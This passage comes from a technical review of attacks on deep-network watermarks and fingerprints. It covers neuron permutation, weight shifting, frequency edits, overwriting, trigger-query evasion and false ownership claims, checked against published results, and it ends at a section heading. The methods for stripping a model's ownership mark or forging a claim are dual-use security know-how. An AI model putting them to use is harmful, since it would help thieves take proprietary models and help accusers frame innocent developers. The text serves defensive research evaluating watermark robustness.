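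Yan and colleagues argue that an owner who has the original marked network for comparison could restore the order and scale as well and read the mark again. They give no figures for this case, and they believe owners usually don't have the original. That seems too pessimistic, because a company that has spent weeks training a network will normally keep a copy.

De Sousa Trias and colleagues also propose a countermeasure to permutation and report that it made the marks robust again. Li (2021), in *Fostering the Robustness of White-Box Deep Neural Network Watermarks by Neuron Alignment*, had already suggested restoring the neurons' order before reading the mark.

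A simple way to undo the reordering and rescaling of neurons is to match them by the direction of their incoming weights. Suppose the original neurons have incoming weights (3, 1) and (1, 2), and the suspect network's neurons have (10, 20) and (6, 2). The suspect's first neuron is the original's second scaled by ten, and its second is the original's first scaled by two. The owner can swap them back and correct the scale. Fine-tuning would make the match less exact, but the right partner should usually still be the closest.

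Alignment can make false accusations more likely, because choosing the neuron order and scale that best fit the original will make any network look more like it, even an unmarked one. The owner should therefore align the unmarked models in the same way before setting the decision threshold. A close match between thousands of neurons would also be strong evidence of copying, even without a watermark. The watermark would then be useful mainly for its message, for example to identify which customer leaked the file.

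### Shifting the mean filter

Permutation and dummy neurons preserve the network's function exactly. An attacker who can accept a small accuracy loss has more options. Lukas and colleagues designed weight shifting against Uchida's scheme and *DeepMarks*, both of which read the mean filter. Reversing the sign of every weight in the layer would flip every bit of Uchida's message, but it would also ruin the network. The attacker instead subtracts a multiple of the mean filter from each filter. If the layer has n filters W₁ to Wₙ with mean m, each filter becomes

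Wᵢ′ = Wᵢ − λ₁ m − λ₂ A

where A is random noise with the same variance as the layer's weights. Without the noise, the new mean is

m′ = (1/n) Σᵢ (Wᵢ − λ₁ m) = (1 − λ₁) m

The filters in a layer usually differ from one another much more than their mean differs from zero. The shift can therefore change the mean completely while changing each filter only a little, and fine-tuning can recover the lost accuracy.

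In the earlier two-weight example of Uchida's scheme, embedding the message 1, 1 gave mean weights of about 0.18 and 0.21, which the key turned into sums of 0.39 and 0.25. With λ₁ = 0.9, the sums shrink to 0.039 and 0.025. Both bits are still 1, but smaller changes can now flip them. If fine-tuning or noise then lowers the second mean weight by 0.02, the second sum falls by 0.04 to −0.015, and its bit flips. Without the shift, the same change would have lowered that sum only to 0.21, and the bit would have stayed 1.

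A λ₁ above 1 is enough by itself to reverse the signs. At 1.5, the sums are −0.195 and −0.125, so both bits are 0. Lukas and colleagues used 1.5 on CIFAR-10, followed by ten epochs of fine-tuning, and 1.3 on ImageNet, followed by five. They describe the noise as small, but it varied as much as the weights on CIFAR-10, where λ₂ was 1, and they added none on ImageNet.

An attack must set λ₁ above 1 to remove a *DeepMarks* mark, unless noise or fine-tuning removes it. The owner reads the mark from a correlation, which stays the same when all the mean weights shrink by the same factor and changes only when their signs reverse.

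Weight shifting removed the marks of Uchida's scheme, *DeepMarks* and *DeepSigns* on both image datasets. It was the only attack in the study that removed Uchida's mark by modifying the source model, though model extraction also produces a model without such marks. On CIFAR-10, weight shifting also removed several trigger-set marks, including Adi's and Unrelated, possibly because of its heavy noise and fine-tuning.

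However, a completely reversed message is suspicious, because an unmarked model is as unlikely to match none of 100 random bits as it is to match all of them. An owner could test for both, but this would double the risk of a false accusation. The test used by Lukas and colleagues doesn't distinguish an erased message from a reversed one. A careful thief would choose λ₁ = 1, which reduces the mean to zero and so erases the message instead of reversing it.

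### Changing the high frequencies

Zhang, Xu and colleagues presented another data-free attack in *Rethinking Removal Attack and Fingerprinting Defense for Model Intellectual Property Protection* at IJCAI 2025. It uses the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a block of numbers as a sum of waves. Low frequencies describe slow changes across the block, and high frequencies describe rapid ones. A row of weights such as 4, 4, 4 contains only the lowest frequency, while 4, −4, 4 consists mostly of high ones.

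The attacker converts each filter in an early layer into frequency coefficients, sets those for the highest frequencies to a fixed value V, and converts the result back into weights. On an AlexNet that labelled 88.33 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, setting the highest third of the frequencies to V = 1 lowered accuracy to 87.61 per cent. Setting the lowest third to 1 lowered it to 10.43 per cent, about the same as random guessing.

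The attack should affect Uchida's mark in particular, because the attacker puts the same value in the same places in every filter. The mean filter keeps these changes in full, whereas random changes would largely cancel out.

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack only on Uchida's watermark. It lowered the network's accuracy from 83.09 to 82.21 per cent and the ownership recognition rate from 100 to 69.14 per cent. This result doesn't support their conclusion that the attack easily defeats white-box watermarks. They don't define the recognition rate, but 69.14 per cent is 177 out of 256, and Uchida and colleagues used 256-bit messages, so it may be the share of correct bits. If so, an unmarked model would do as well less than once in a billion attempts, and the rate would be well above the threshold of 0.58 that Lukas and colleagues measured for this scheme on both image collections.

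A larger V might remove the watermark completely. The attack lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, so a thief could tolerate a stronger one.

### Writing a second mark over the first

A thief can destroy a mark by embedding a second one, because the two messages require different changes to the same weights. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* addresses this problem with NeuralMark.

NeuralMark makes it likely that the owner and the thief use different weights. The owner generates a random key matrix and hashes it with a cryptographic hash function to get the 256-bit message. To filter the layer's weights, the owner lines them up with repeated copies of the message and keeps only those matched with a 1. The owner repeats this on the remaining weights, four times by default, then averages neighbouring weights among those left and embeds the message in the averages much as Uchida did.

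For example, suppose a layer has 16 weights, the owner's message is 1010 and the thief's is 0110. After one round, each keeps eight weights, and they share four: numbers 3, 7, 11 and 15. After the second round, the owner keeps numbers 1, 5, 9 and 13, the thief keeps 3, 6, 11 and 14, and they share none. With long random messages and four rounds, each party keeps about a sixteenth of the weights, and about a sixteenth of those should also be among the other party's.

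In the main overwriting test, the attacker adapted a ResNet-18 from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 while embedding a second message. The attacker knew which layer held the mark and could train for 100 epochs. The table gives the percentage of the owner's bits still correct after the attack. Strength is the weight of the attacker's embedding loss, and the VoteMark scheme takes a majority vote over several noisy readings.

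| Attack setting | Uchida | Greedy Residuals | VoteMark | NeuralMark | Accuracy of NeuralMark network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength 1, learning rate 0.001 | 100 | 48.8 | 100 | 100 | 93.7 |
| Strength 100 | 94.5 | 54.3 | 96.5 | 100 | 93.5 |
| Strength 1,000 | 53.9 | 49.6 | 59.4 | 100 | 93.1 |
| Learning rate 0.005 | 73.0 | 50.0 | 78.9 | 99.6 | 91.8 |
| Learning rate 0.01 | 62.1 | 49.6 | 60.2 | 92.2 | 91.6 |
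| Learning rate 0.1 | 47.3 | 53.1 | 54.3 | 50.8 | 75.2 |

The filter clearly works against a stronger embedding loss, which acts mainly on the weights the thief selects. It helps less against a higher learning rate, because ordinary training moves every weight in the layer. A learning rate of 0.1 removed the mark but also much of the network's accuracy. A harder test would start at a high rate and then lower it to let accuracy recover, as Gan and colleagues did in their fine-tuning attack.

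The averaging step is meant to resist fine-tuning and pruning. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* compares NeuralMark with a version that omits it. After fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.01, the full scheme kept 96.9 per cent of its bits and the reduced one kept 81.6 per cent, below the 88.28 per cent that NeuralMark requires. When the attacker set 80 per cent of the marked layer's weights to zero, the full scheme kept 99.2 per cent of its bits and the reduced one 69.9 per cent. But at that level of pruning, the network with the full scheme labelled under 10 per cent of CIFAR-100 pictures correctly, so it would be useless to a thief. At 40 per cent pruning, a more relevant test, the network's accuracy was 69.9 per cent and the full scheme kept all its bits.

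NeuralMark tests its mark on 13 network designs, including three vision transformers and two text generators. The owner could read back every bit of the mark in all 13, with little effect on the networks' performance. However, this shows only that the mark can be embedded in many kinds of network. NeuralMark tests forging, overwriting, fine-tuning and pruning attacks on AlexNet and ResNet-18. It does not test permutation, dummy neurons, weight shifting or changes to the high frequencies.

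Permutation would probably be a serious problem for NeuralMark, which selects weights by their position in one long list. Even reordering the filters within the marked layer, which Uchida's scheme tolerates, would make it select the wrong weights. Dummy neurons would lengthen the list and misalign the message from the first inserted weight onwards. Weight shifting might do less damage, since NeuralMark doesn't read the mean filter. To recover the watermark after the first two attacks, the owner would have to remove the dummy neurons and restore the original order before applying NeuralMark's filter.

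## Blocking the ownership test and counterfeiting ownership

The remaining attacks target the ownership test itself. A thief can interfere with the owner's queries, and a thief or a dishonest competitor can produce false evidence of ownership.

### Changing every incoming image

The thief runs the service, so they can alter each picture before the network classifies it. Choi and colleagues tested denoising, JPEG compression, blurring, and rounding pixel values to a few evenly spaced levels. None of these changes removed a mark made with any of five schemes (Adi's, Content, Noise, Unrelated and ChainMarks) on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100.

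The thief doesn't know which images are triggers and must therefore apply the same change, such as blurring, to every customer's picture. The change has to disrupt most of the triggers, and one that strong will usually spoil ordinary pictures too. With Adi's scheme on CIFAR-10, the owner needs only 16 of 100 triggers to match, so blurring would have to disrupt at least 85.

### Detecting the owner's queries

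A thief who could recognise the trigger images would not have to alter anything else. Lee and colleagues tested an attack, which they call evasion, that works like this:

1. For each class, the thief trains an autoencoder to reproduce ordinary pictures of that class.
2. When an image arrives, the stolen network classifies it, and the autoencoder for that class tries to reproduce it.
3. The thief measures the difference between the image and its reproduction in three ways. If any of the three exceeds a limit, the service returns a random label.

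Lee and colleagues set the limits so that the detector flagged at most 0.1 per cent of the pictures used to train the autoencoders. They then tested it on equal numbers of trigger images and ordinary pictures, so guessing would be right half the time. Its accuracy was at least 85 per cent for 38 of the 55 networks. The table gives its percentage accuracy for eight of the eleven schemes.

| Scheme | MNIST | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
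|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Stitching | 99.5 | 97.5 | 100 | 93.5 | 91.0 |
| Noise | 98.4 | 97.8 | 99.6 | 90.2 | 90.3 |
| Content | 98.3 | 97.6 | 98.6 | 79.6 | 89.2 |
| Encoder | 94.8 | 85.6 | 89.4 | 79.4 | 87.1 |
| Jia | 98.6 | 92.2 | 52.5 | 84.5 | 87.8 |
| Unrelated | 98.3 | 97.9 | 49.7 | 39.4 | 86.7 |
| Adi | 99.5 | 87.0 | 67.5 | 60.0 | 81.0 |
| Exp | 62.5 | 85.5 | 78.0 | 55.5 | 82.0 |

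A detector accuracy of 85 per cent may not be enough to defeat the ownership test, although Lee and colleagues count it as a success. If the detector never flags an ordinary picture, it catches 70 of 100 triggers at that accuracy. The other 30 still return the planted label. The 70 caught triggers get random labels, and with ten classes about 7 of those match by chance. The owner therefore gets about 37 matches, more than twice the 16 needed for Adi's scheme on CIFAR-10. To bring the expected number below 16, the detector would have to catch about 95 triggers. On CIFAR-10, the attack clearly works against Frontier Stitching and Noise, but not against Adi's scheme.

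The detector can also make far more false alarms than the 0.1 per cent limit suggests. Its accuracy for Unrelated on TinyImageNet was 39.4 per cent, which is worse than guessing. It flagged ordinary pictures more often than triggers, and at least 21 per cent of the ordinary pictures must have set it off. Each autoencoder for TinyImageNet had only about 25 training pictures, so many new pictures probably differed enough from those to be flagged. Few customers would pay for a service that gave random labels to a fifth of their pictures.

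### Triggers that look like ordinary pictures

Lee and colleagues consider only Exp robust against this attack, because its trigger images resemble the training pictures. Even against Exp, the detector was right 82 per cent of the time on CIFAR-100 and 85.5 per cent on GTSRB, probably because of the planted labels. If the network labels an ordinary picture of a cat "ship", the picture goes to the autoencoder for ships, which reproduces it badly.

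Zhu, Liang and colleagues, in *Reliable Model Watermarking* (2024), avoid this clue by giving their trigger images correct labels. They make the images with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a picture by removing a little noise at each step. The pictures clearly belong to a certain class, but an ordinary classifier gets them wrong. To make one, the owner pushes the picture towards misclassification at up to three stages:

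1. The owner adjusts the initial noise to raise the classifier's loss on the finished picture. Calculating the gradient through every denoising step would take too long, so the owner treats the combined effect of those steps as a constant.
2. At each denoising step, the owner changes the picture x slightly, to x + ξ∇ₓL(f(x), c), where c is the correct class, L the loss and ξ the size of the change.
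3. The owner can edit the finished picture further if it doesn't yet fool the classifier.

The owner then trains the network to classify these pictures correctly. Correct answers alone are weak evidence of theft, since a better classifier might also give them. Zhu and colleagues therefore score a network by its accuracy on these pictures minus its accuracy on a control set of similar pictures that the marked network still gets wrong. A better classifier should do well on both sets. Unmarked models scored between −1 and 0.2 per cent on the three image collections.

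To test whether a thief could filter out the triggers, they used a standard outlier detector on features from CLIP, a public image model. The table gives the watermark accuracy after filtering, in per cent.

| Scheme | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia | 78.8 | 17.4 | 61.4 |
| Bansal | 73.8 | 47.6 | 52.8 |
| Margin-based | 75.2 | 62.8 | 36.0 |
| MEA-Defender | 34.2 | 37.8 | 1.2 |
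| Zhu | 91.8 | 94.0 | 93.4 |

The filter lowered the test accuracy of networks with Zhu's mark by 5 to 8 points, so it hurt the thief more than the owner.

Correct labels also avoid a side effect of planting wrong ones, which can make a network easier to fool with small changes to an image. Zhu and colleagues made a network with Jia's mark misclassify 83 per cent of ImageNette pictures by changing at most 200 pixels in each, less than half a per cent of the image. Under the same attack, an unmarked network and one with Zhu's own mark each misclassified about 2.5 per cent.

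### Planting or computing a second trigger set

In a piracy attack, the thief trains the stolen network on a second trigger set, much as a thief can overwrite a mark in the weights. In an ambiguity attack, the thief doesn't change the network, but computes adversarial examples that it gives labels of the thief's choice. For example, the thief could imperceptibly alter pictures of apples until a CIFAR-10 network labels them "airplane", then present them as an Unrelated trigger set.

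Lee and colleagues argue that neither attack helps a thief who leaves the owner's mark in place. A judge can ask both parties for an equally accurate network that responds to neither trigger set. The owner can hand over the network as it was before embedding, but the thief has only the marked version. A judge can settle disputes over watermarked pictures the same way, by asking for the unmarked original. They add that a thief who could remove the owner's mark would have used the cleaned network for the service, so there would have been no dispute.

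The argument assumes that an unmarked version exists. Choi and colleagues train on the trigger images from the start, because an earlier comparison found that this makes marks harder to remove. An owner who does the same would need a second training run to produce an unmarked network.

It also assumes that the unmarked version does not give the thief's images the labels the thief chose. This is likely after piracy, because the thief trained only the stolen copy on those images, but doubtful after an ambiguity attack. Images that fool one network often fool similar ones, and the versions before and after embedding the watermark are more similar than most networks.

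Removing a watermark often reduces a network's accuracy, so a thief who could remove it might still sell the marked network and keep the cleaned version to show a judge.

### Removing the mark before claiming the network

Lee and colleagues think a thief who combines the two steps is more dangerous. In their test, the thief first made a copy by model extraction, which often loses the owner's mark, and then claimed ownership of the copy using an Unrelated trigger set.

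With piracy, copies of 24 of the 55 networks returned a larger share of the thief's trigger labels than of the owner's, and the gap was at least 60 percentage points for 21 of those 24. These counts exclude copies that lost more than five percentage points of test accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the copy of the network with Frontier Stitching returned 98 per cent of the thief's labels and 6 per cent of the owner's. Nearly all the successes were on MNIST, GTSRB and CIFAR-10, because extraction lowered accuracy too much on the other two datasets.

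With computed images, the thief led by at least 20 points on 23 networks. Removing the owner's mark was the hard part, since most of the extracted copies returned nearly all the labels the thief wanted.

Some of the attacks counted as successful would not convince a judge. The piracy count includes a GTSRB network that still returned 61 per cent of the owner's labels, which would be strong evidence of theft if unmarked models rarely return them. The thief's new trigger set also doesn't support a claim to the owner's own network unless it works on that network too.

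### False claims against independent networks

Registration is a simpler way to settle a dispute between an owner and a thief. Before releasing the network, the owner publishes a dated cryptographic commitment to it and to the watermark key. A thief can forge a key for the network only after gaining access to it, when the owner's commitment is already on record. Liu and colleagues point out that the judge can then compare the dates. They knew of no model that had been registered this way.

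A date doesn't help if the accuser is the dishonest party. In a false claim, as Liu and colleagues define it, the accuser registers a key before the competitor has trained the network, and without knowing anything about its design. The judge accepts the claim if:

- the accuser's own network returns enough of the registered labels;
- the competitor's network does too;
- the key matches the commitment;
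- the accuser's commitment is older than any the competitor has made.

The attack works because networks trained on similar pictures tend to make similar mistakes. The accuser trains a source model F₀ and n helper networks F₁ to Fₙ on the same kind of data as the competitor's, then alters 100 pictures to fool all of them. For a picture x with true label y, the accuser raises

L(x, y) = loss(F₀(x), y) + (1/n) Σᵢ loss(Fᵢ(x), y)

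by the fast gradient sign method, repeated for 100 small steps. No pixel may change by more than 16 of its 256 brightness levels, so a person can still recognise the picture. The accuser registers the wrong labels that result. If the scheme requires a particular wrong label, the accuser lowers the loss for that label instead, though such images transfer less easily.

This defeats the protection that random labels give Adi's scheme. The chance of a false match is easy to calculate only if nobody has chosen the labels to suit the networks, and here the accuser has.

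Schemes with correct labels are even easier to abuse. For Frontier Stitching and BlackMarks, the accuser can register ordinary pictures with their true labels, and any good classifier will pass the test. Zhu's control set would not prevent this, because an accuser could register easy pictures as triggers and transferable adversarial examples as controls. Most independent networks would then classify the triggers correctly and the controls incorrectly.

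Liu and colleagues tested the attack at two thresholds. The strict threshold is the lowest score of any copy of a marked network, and the middle threshold is halfway between that score and the highest score of an unmarked model. The table gives the percentage of registered labels that independent networks returned. On CIFAR-10 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the competitor used a different design and different training pictures.

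| Target | | Adi | Jia | Encoder | DAWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Middle threshold | 29.0 | 32.9 | 61.5 | 38.5 |
| | Strict threshold | 48.0 | 64.0 | 100 | 76.0 |
| | False claim | 94.3 | 69.3 | 94.3 | 69.3 |
| ImageNet subset | Middle threshold | 23.5 | 37.5 | 65.0 | 42.5 |
| | Strict threshold | 32.0 | 63.0 | 100 | 82.0 |
| | False claim | 72.6 | 87.6 | 72.6 | 87.6 |
| Amazon Rekognition | Middle threshold | 42.4 | 2.9 | 55.5 | 26.0 |
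| | Strict threshold | 59.0 | 2.0 | 56.0 | 45.0 |
| | False claim | 68.4 | 68.0 | 68.4 | 68.0 |

Every false claim passed the middle threshold. Liu and colleagues write that only Encoder resisted false claims at the strict threshold, but in their results DAWN also resisted them on CIFAR-10, and Encoder failed to on Rekognition. A strict threshold of 100 per cent would be of little use anyway, because a thief could defeat the ownership test by making a single trigger fail.

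Liu and colleagues had no information about the network or training data behind Rekognition, a commercial service that recognises features of faces. They trained a small network, with two helpers, on the public face collection CelebA. Some of the thresholds for this test are too low to be informative. For Jia's scheme, copies of the marked network scored lower than unmarked models. But there were only two possible labels, so the result can also be compared with coin tosses, which would match 66 or more of 100 labels less than once in a thousand attempts. Rekognition matched 68 on average.

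The attack takes little compute. On CIFAR-10, training ten helpers and computing the images took a little over three hours on one graphics processor. The accuser doesn't need a highly accurate network either. At the middle threshold, a source model with 75 per cent accuracy was enough to claim a competitor's network with 86.3 per cent accuracy.

### What a judge could check

Registration in advance can't stop this attack, because the accuser never needs to see the competitor's network. But it does make the attack harder, because without registration an accuser could query the competitor's service and compute images that need to fool only that network.

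In the most practical check that Liu and colleagues propose, the judge trains several independent networks and runs the accuser's key on them. If those networks also pass the ownership test, the judge rejects the claim. An accuser who could file many claims might learn enough about the judge's networks to compute images that falsely show ownership of other networks but not of the judge's, so the judge would have to limit the number of claims or charge a fee for each.

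The judge could also choose the trigger images and labels. This would suit Adi's scheme, but the owner would have to involve the judge for every network they release, even if no dispute arises. It would not work for DAWN, whose triggers come from customers' queries.

A cryptographic proof that the accuser followed the scheme's procedure would not establish ownership. In schemes like Adi's, the accuser supplies the initial images, which could already be adversarial examples.

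Innocent competitors could protect themselves by training their networks to resist adversarial examples. In a CIFAR-10 test, this cut the matches from 94.3 to 32.5 per cent, which is still above the middle threshold for Adi's scheme. It also lowered test accuracy from 86.3 to 83.1 per cent and made training 3 to 30 times slower.

### Keys from a cryptographic chain

ChainMarks restricts which images can serve as triggers. The owner picks a secret seed and hashes it to get an image of random-looking noise, then hashes that image to get the next one, and so on. The labels come from the owner's digital signature, written as a number with one possible digit for each class. With ten classes, a signature that begins 3, 0, 7 gives the first three images the labels 3, 0 and 7.

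Each of these images must be the hash of the one before, so altering them to get the right labels breaks the chain. Gradient descent can't take this rule into account, because a hash function has no useful gradient. In tests by Choi and colleagues on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, an ambiguity attack succeeded against Adi's scheme, Content, Noise and Unrelated but failed against ChainMarks. The chain should also block the false claims that Liu and colleagues describe, because those claims depend on altered images.

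A forger can still guess a signature that passes. Choi and colleagues propose a threshold of 14 matches for CIFAR-10, which is so low that about one signature in eight passes with almost any seed. They suggest that the signature could be a hash of the owner's name, so a forger could try different spellings until one works. Reaching even 29 matches would take only about ten million attempts, and an ordinary computer can calculate that many hashes in under a minute. The judge can prevent this by calculating the expected number of matches from the digits the claimant submits.

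The owner can reveal the chain a few images at a time, starting with the last ones calculated. A thief who learns the first 20 revealed can block them but can't work out the rest. However, images of pure noise are easy to tell from photographs, and none of the 17 attacks that Choi and colleagues tried involves detecting the triggers.

### Signatures and targeted fingerprints

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, put the watermark in a separate program that runs alongside the classifier. The program looks for a message and a digital signature in each input. If the signature is valid, the program replaces the network's answer with a planted one. Anyone with the public key can check a signature, but creating one requires the owner's private key. Ngo et al. prove that even someone who has seen many validly signed inputs can't make a new one, provided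 the signature scheme is secure. Because the watermark isn't in the network's weights, fine-tuning doesn't weaken it.

The proofs cover attackers with black-box access. A thief who has the whole file could delete the checking program. Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that the mark does not protect against model extraction, and suggest limiting queries or requiring users to authenticate.

Input changes could be a greater problem here than for ordinary trigger sets. In a related attack, Ngo and colleagues hide the signature in the lowest bits of the pixel values. If the watermark also stores its signature there, a thief could reset those bits in every incoming image, which would invalidate the signature but hardly affect ordinary classification.

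*FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) addresses false ownership claims based on fingerprints, which leave the owner's network unchanged. Many fingerprinting methods compare how two networks respond to a set of test images and treat similar responses as evidence of copying. An accuser can exploit this by using images that every good network classifies correctly and with high confidence. Shao and colleagues make such images by reversing the fast gradient sign method, so that each change lowers the loss instead of raising it.

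They tried this against three methods on two image collections. The table gives the distance between the accuser's network and other networks. A smaller distance suggests copying.

| Method | Images | Independent network, before attack | Independent network, after attack | Genuine copies, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDiff | Dogs | 0.131 | 0.093 | 0.108 |
| ModelDiff | Flowers | 0.114 | 0.083 | 0.092 |
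| Zest | Dogs | 0.177 | 0.114 | 0.095 |
| Zest | Flowers | 0.161 | 0.098 | 0.072 |
| SAC | Dogs | 0.080 | 0.078 | 0.079 |
| SAC | Flowers | 0.094 | 0.092 | 0.081 |

Shao and colleagues conclude that all three methods are vulnerable. Their evidence is clear for ModelDiff, where the independent network ended up closer to the accuser's than genuine copies were. With Zest, the independent network stayed 20 to 36 per cent further away than the average copy, so the verdict would depend on the threshold. SAC could barely distinguish independent networks from copies even before the attack.

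FIT-Print compares the suspect network with a fixed target instead of with the owner's network. The target is a list of values, each +1 or −1. The owner alters the test images until their own network's responses, converted into a list of the same length, are close to the target. A suspect network counts as a copy only if its responses are also close to the target. Images that are easy for every network no longer help the accuser, because it is not enough for the two networks to respond alike.

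Shao and colleagues report that FIT-Print identified every reused network, wrongly flagged no independent one and stopped all the false claims they tried. For this protection to hold, the target should come from the judge or from something else the accuser can't choose. Otherwise, an accuser could compute transferable images first and then register whatever pattern those images produce, which would give them the same freedom as before.

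## Why published tests overstated robustness

The papers that introduced these watermarks also tested them, and nearly always found them robust. Most of those results were probably genuine, but surviving a few attacks shows much less than the word "robust" suggests.

### The lowest score so far

Let w(a) be the watermark accuracy that remains after an attack a. A scheme is only as robust as its worst case, which is the lowest score that any attack can reach while the network stays useful:

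R = min w(a), over all attacks a within the accuracy limit

Nobody can run all possible attacks, so a paper reports the minimum over a short list S. The minimum over a part of a set can't be lower than the minimum over the whole, so

R ≤ min w(a), over the attacks in S

The published score is therefore an upper bound, which another attack can lower but never raise.

The Unrelated mark on CIFAR-10 shows how far the bound can fall as more attacks are tried on the same mark. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, pruning left 100 per cent of the trigger labels and fine-tuning left 99.1 per cent. Zhang and colleagues, who designed the scheme, had tried only these two removal attacks. Model extraction lowers the bound to 95.3 per cent. Fine-tuning by an attacker who knows the scheme lowers it to 17.3 per cent, and extraction by the same attacker lowers it to 9.0 per cent, below the threshold of 14.85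 per cent that Lukas and colleagues measured.

Bounds from different lists of attacks also can't show which of two schemes is more robust. A mark that keeps 90 per cent of its labels after two mild attacks may be weaker than one that keeps 60 per cent after ten.

### Attacks that nobody tried

Lee and colleagues checked which of six known attacks the original papers had tried on each of their eleven schemes. The papers covered 28 of the 66 combinations. For ten schemes they had tried at most three attacks, and for Mark none. The exception was Jia's scheme, with five. (The audit speaks of eleven studies, but three of the schemes come from one paper, so there were nine.)

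The next table sets the audit beside the number of networks on which each attack succeeded when Lee and colleagues ran it themselves.

| Attack | Schemes whose papers had tried it (of 11) | Networks on which it succeeded (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 8 | 36 |
| Pruning | 8 | 7 |
| Piracy | 4 | 24 |
| Ambiguity | 4 | 23 |
| Evasion | 3 | 38 |
| Model extraction | 1 | 26 |

(The counts for fine-tuning, pruning and extraction use the 80 per cent threshold. Piracy and ambiguity attacks followed an extraction.)

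The gaps in testing were worse than the count suggests. Pruning, one of the two most popular tests, was by far the easiest to pass. Only Jia and colleagues had tried extraction, which Lukas and colleagues later found to be the most effective kind of attack against most marks. The evasion figure deserves less weight, because a detector that counts as successful here may still miss enough trigger images for the owner to prove ownership.

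It is less clear how much blame the designers deserve. Lee and colleagues write that all six attacks existed when each scheme appeared. That is fair for the underlying techniques, but some came from other fields, and designers who read only the watermarking literature would have missed them. The evasion attack, for instance, adapts MagNet, a 2017 defence against adversarial examples. Transfer learning was a common way to train image classifiers, but nobody had tested it for removing watermarks before Lukas and colleagues included it among their 29 attacks.

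### Attacks at less than full strength

Some schemes failed against attacks that their designers had already tried. Lee and colleagues count six such schemes out of eleven in one place and five in another. Their results point to seven schemes from six papers, so the count of six may refer to papers. The seven are Content, Noise, Adi's, Jia's, Encoder, Passport and the trigger-set version of *DeepSigns*. The designers of all seven had tested fine-tuning, and in the later tests each scheme fell below the 80 per cent threshold on at least one image collection.

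Adi's scheme is on that list only because the threshold is so high. It kept at least half of its random labels in every successful attack, far more than chance would explain. The other six schemes each dropped to 14 per cent or less on at least one collection, so the earlier tests had missed real weaknesses in them.

Published tests usually overstated robustness because of the settings chosen for the attacks. Gan and colleagues showed that raising the learning rate alone can turn an ineffective fine-tuning attack into a highly effective one. Encoder's designers also tested evasion and found their scheme robust, but a detector built by Lee and colleagues was right 79 to 95 per cent of the time. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to the naive version of the attack used in the original paper.

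Studies disagree even about whether blurring works. Lukas and colleagues tried three kinds of blurring filter at several strengths. They report that input smoothing and an autoencoder that reconstructs each picture were effective against Adi's scheme and Noise on CIFAR-10, although a Gaussian filter alone removed neither mark. Choi and colleagues found that no input change removed either mark. Different settings may not fully explain the disagreement, because Choi and colleagues trained their networks on the trigger images from the start, whereas Lukas and colleagues added the marks to trained networks.

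A designer is unlikely to stop tuning a watermark while it is failing, but has little reason to keep tuning an attack that has already failed. This raises published robustness scores even when designers are honest.

### Attackers who know or own too little

According to Lee and colleagues, none of the earlier studies had considered an attacker who adapts to the watermarking scheme. This omission can change whether a scheme is judged robust. Lukas and colleagues would have judged DAWN robust on CIFAR-10 if they had not tested it with smooth retraining, an attack they wrote specifically for that scheme.

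Some papers also assume that the attacker has limited computing power. Lukas and colleagues name the papers on Uchida's scheme, Adi's scheme and *DeepMarks* among them. The assumption is reasonable in cryptography because a key can be lengthened until breaking it would take longer than anyone could wait. No theory shows that the owner of a watermark can make removal harder in this way, and computing power is cheap at the scale of these tests.

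Limiting an attacker's labelled data also restricts the attack less than it seems to. Lukas and colleagues found that the source model's predictions can replace the true labels. Pre-trained networks are free to download from sites such as ONNX and Model Zoo, so a test that excludes them leaves out a tool attackers can easily get.

An attacker with plenty of computing power and a million unlabelled photographs still has a reason to steal a classifier, because they lack the labels to train their own. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter*, the *NeuralMark* paper, instead gives the attacker the original training data and limits their computing power. It argues that an unlimited attacker makes no sense, since a thief with enough data and computing power could train a network honestly. That is a reasonable objection, but it only rules out an attacker who has everything, including the labels. The thief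 in the paper's own scenario already has the labels and would save only the computation needed for training.

### One attack at a time

A thief can use several attacks in a row, but most papers test them separately. Separate tests would miss a combination like the one Lukas and colleagues used to remove all eleven watermarks.

The practice is partly excusable because there are so many combinations. With 29 attacks there are 29 × 28 = 812 ordered pairs, and each would need its own run for every scheme and every choice of settings. Some pairs, however, need almost no extra computation. For example, Lukas and colleagues always reordered the network's neurons when they tested attacks that change the input pictures, and this was enough to make *DeepSigns* fail against that whole group of attacks.

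Another natural combination is to extract a copy of the model and then remove the mark from the copy. Xiao and colleagues observe that the designers of entangled marks concentrated on surviving extraction and paid too little attention to what happens afterward. In their tests, Jia's mark passed to the copy almost intact, so testing extraction alone would have given a nearly perfect result, but their removal attack, WRK, then removed the mark.

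### Attacks that fail on accuracy

The limit on accuracy loss is necessary, but it can mislead a reader who takes each failed attack as evidence of a strong mark.

Lee and colleagues ran nine attacks, six ordinary and three adaptive, on eleven schemes, which makes 99 attempts per image collection. Their successes add up as follows:

| | MNIST | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
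| Successful attempts out of 99 | 72 | 67 | 55 | 19 | 14 |
| Classes | 10 | 43 | 10 | 200 | 100 |
| Attacker's own pictures per class, roughly | 500 | 150 | 500 | 25 | 50 |

When models trained on CIFAR-100 were extracted, the copies kept at most 11 per cent of the trigger labels for nine of the eleven marks. None of these attempts counts as a success, because the copies had lost more than five percentage points of accuracy. By this count, the marks look four or five times safer on the last two datasets than on MNIST.

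Lee and colleagues explain that accuracy falls more when a task has many classes, but the last row of the table suggests that the shortage of pictures mattered at least as much. GTSRB has 43 classes and was almost as vulnerable as MNIST, but its attacker had far more pictures per class than the attackers on TinyImageNet and CIFAR-100.

Lukas and colleagues also tested removal on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, using an attacker better supplied with pictures. Removing Jia's mark lowered accuracy by about three points, and removing any other mark lowered it by two points or less. On CIFAR-10 the loss was below one point. Removal was generally harder on ImageNet, so large tasks do seem to give some protection, but much of the apparent safety on CIFAR-100 probably came from giving the attacker only 50 pictures per class.

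### A class that disappears

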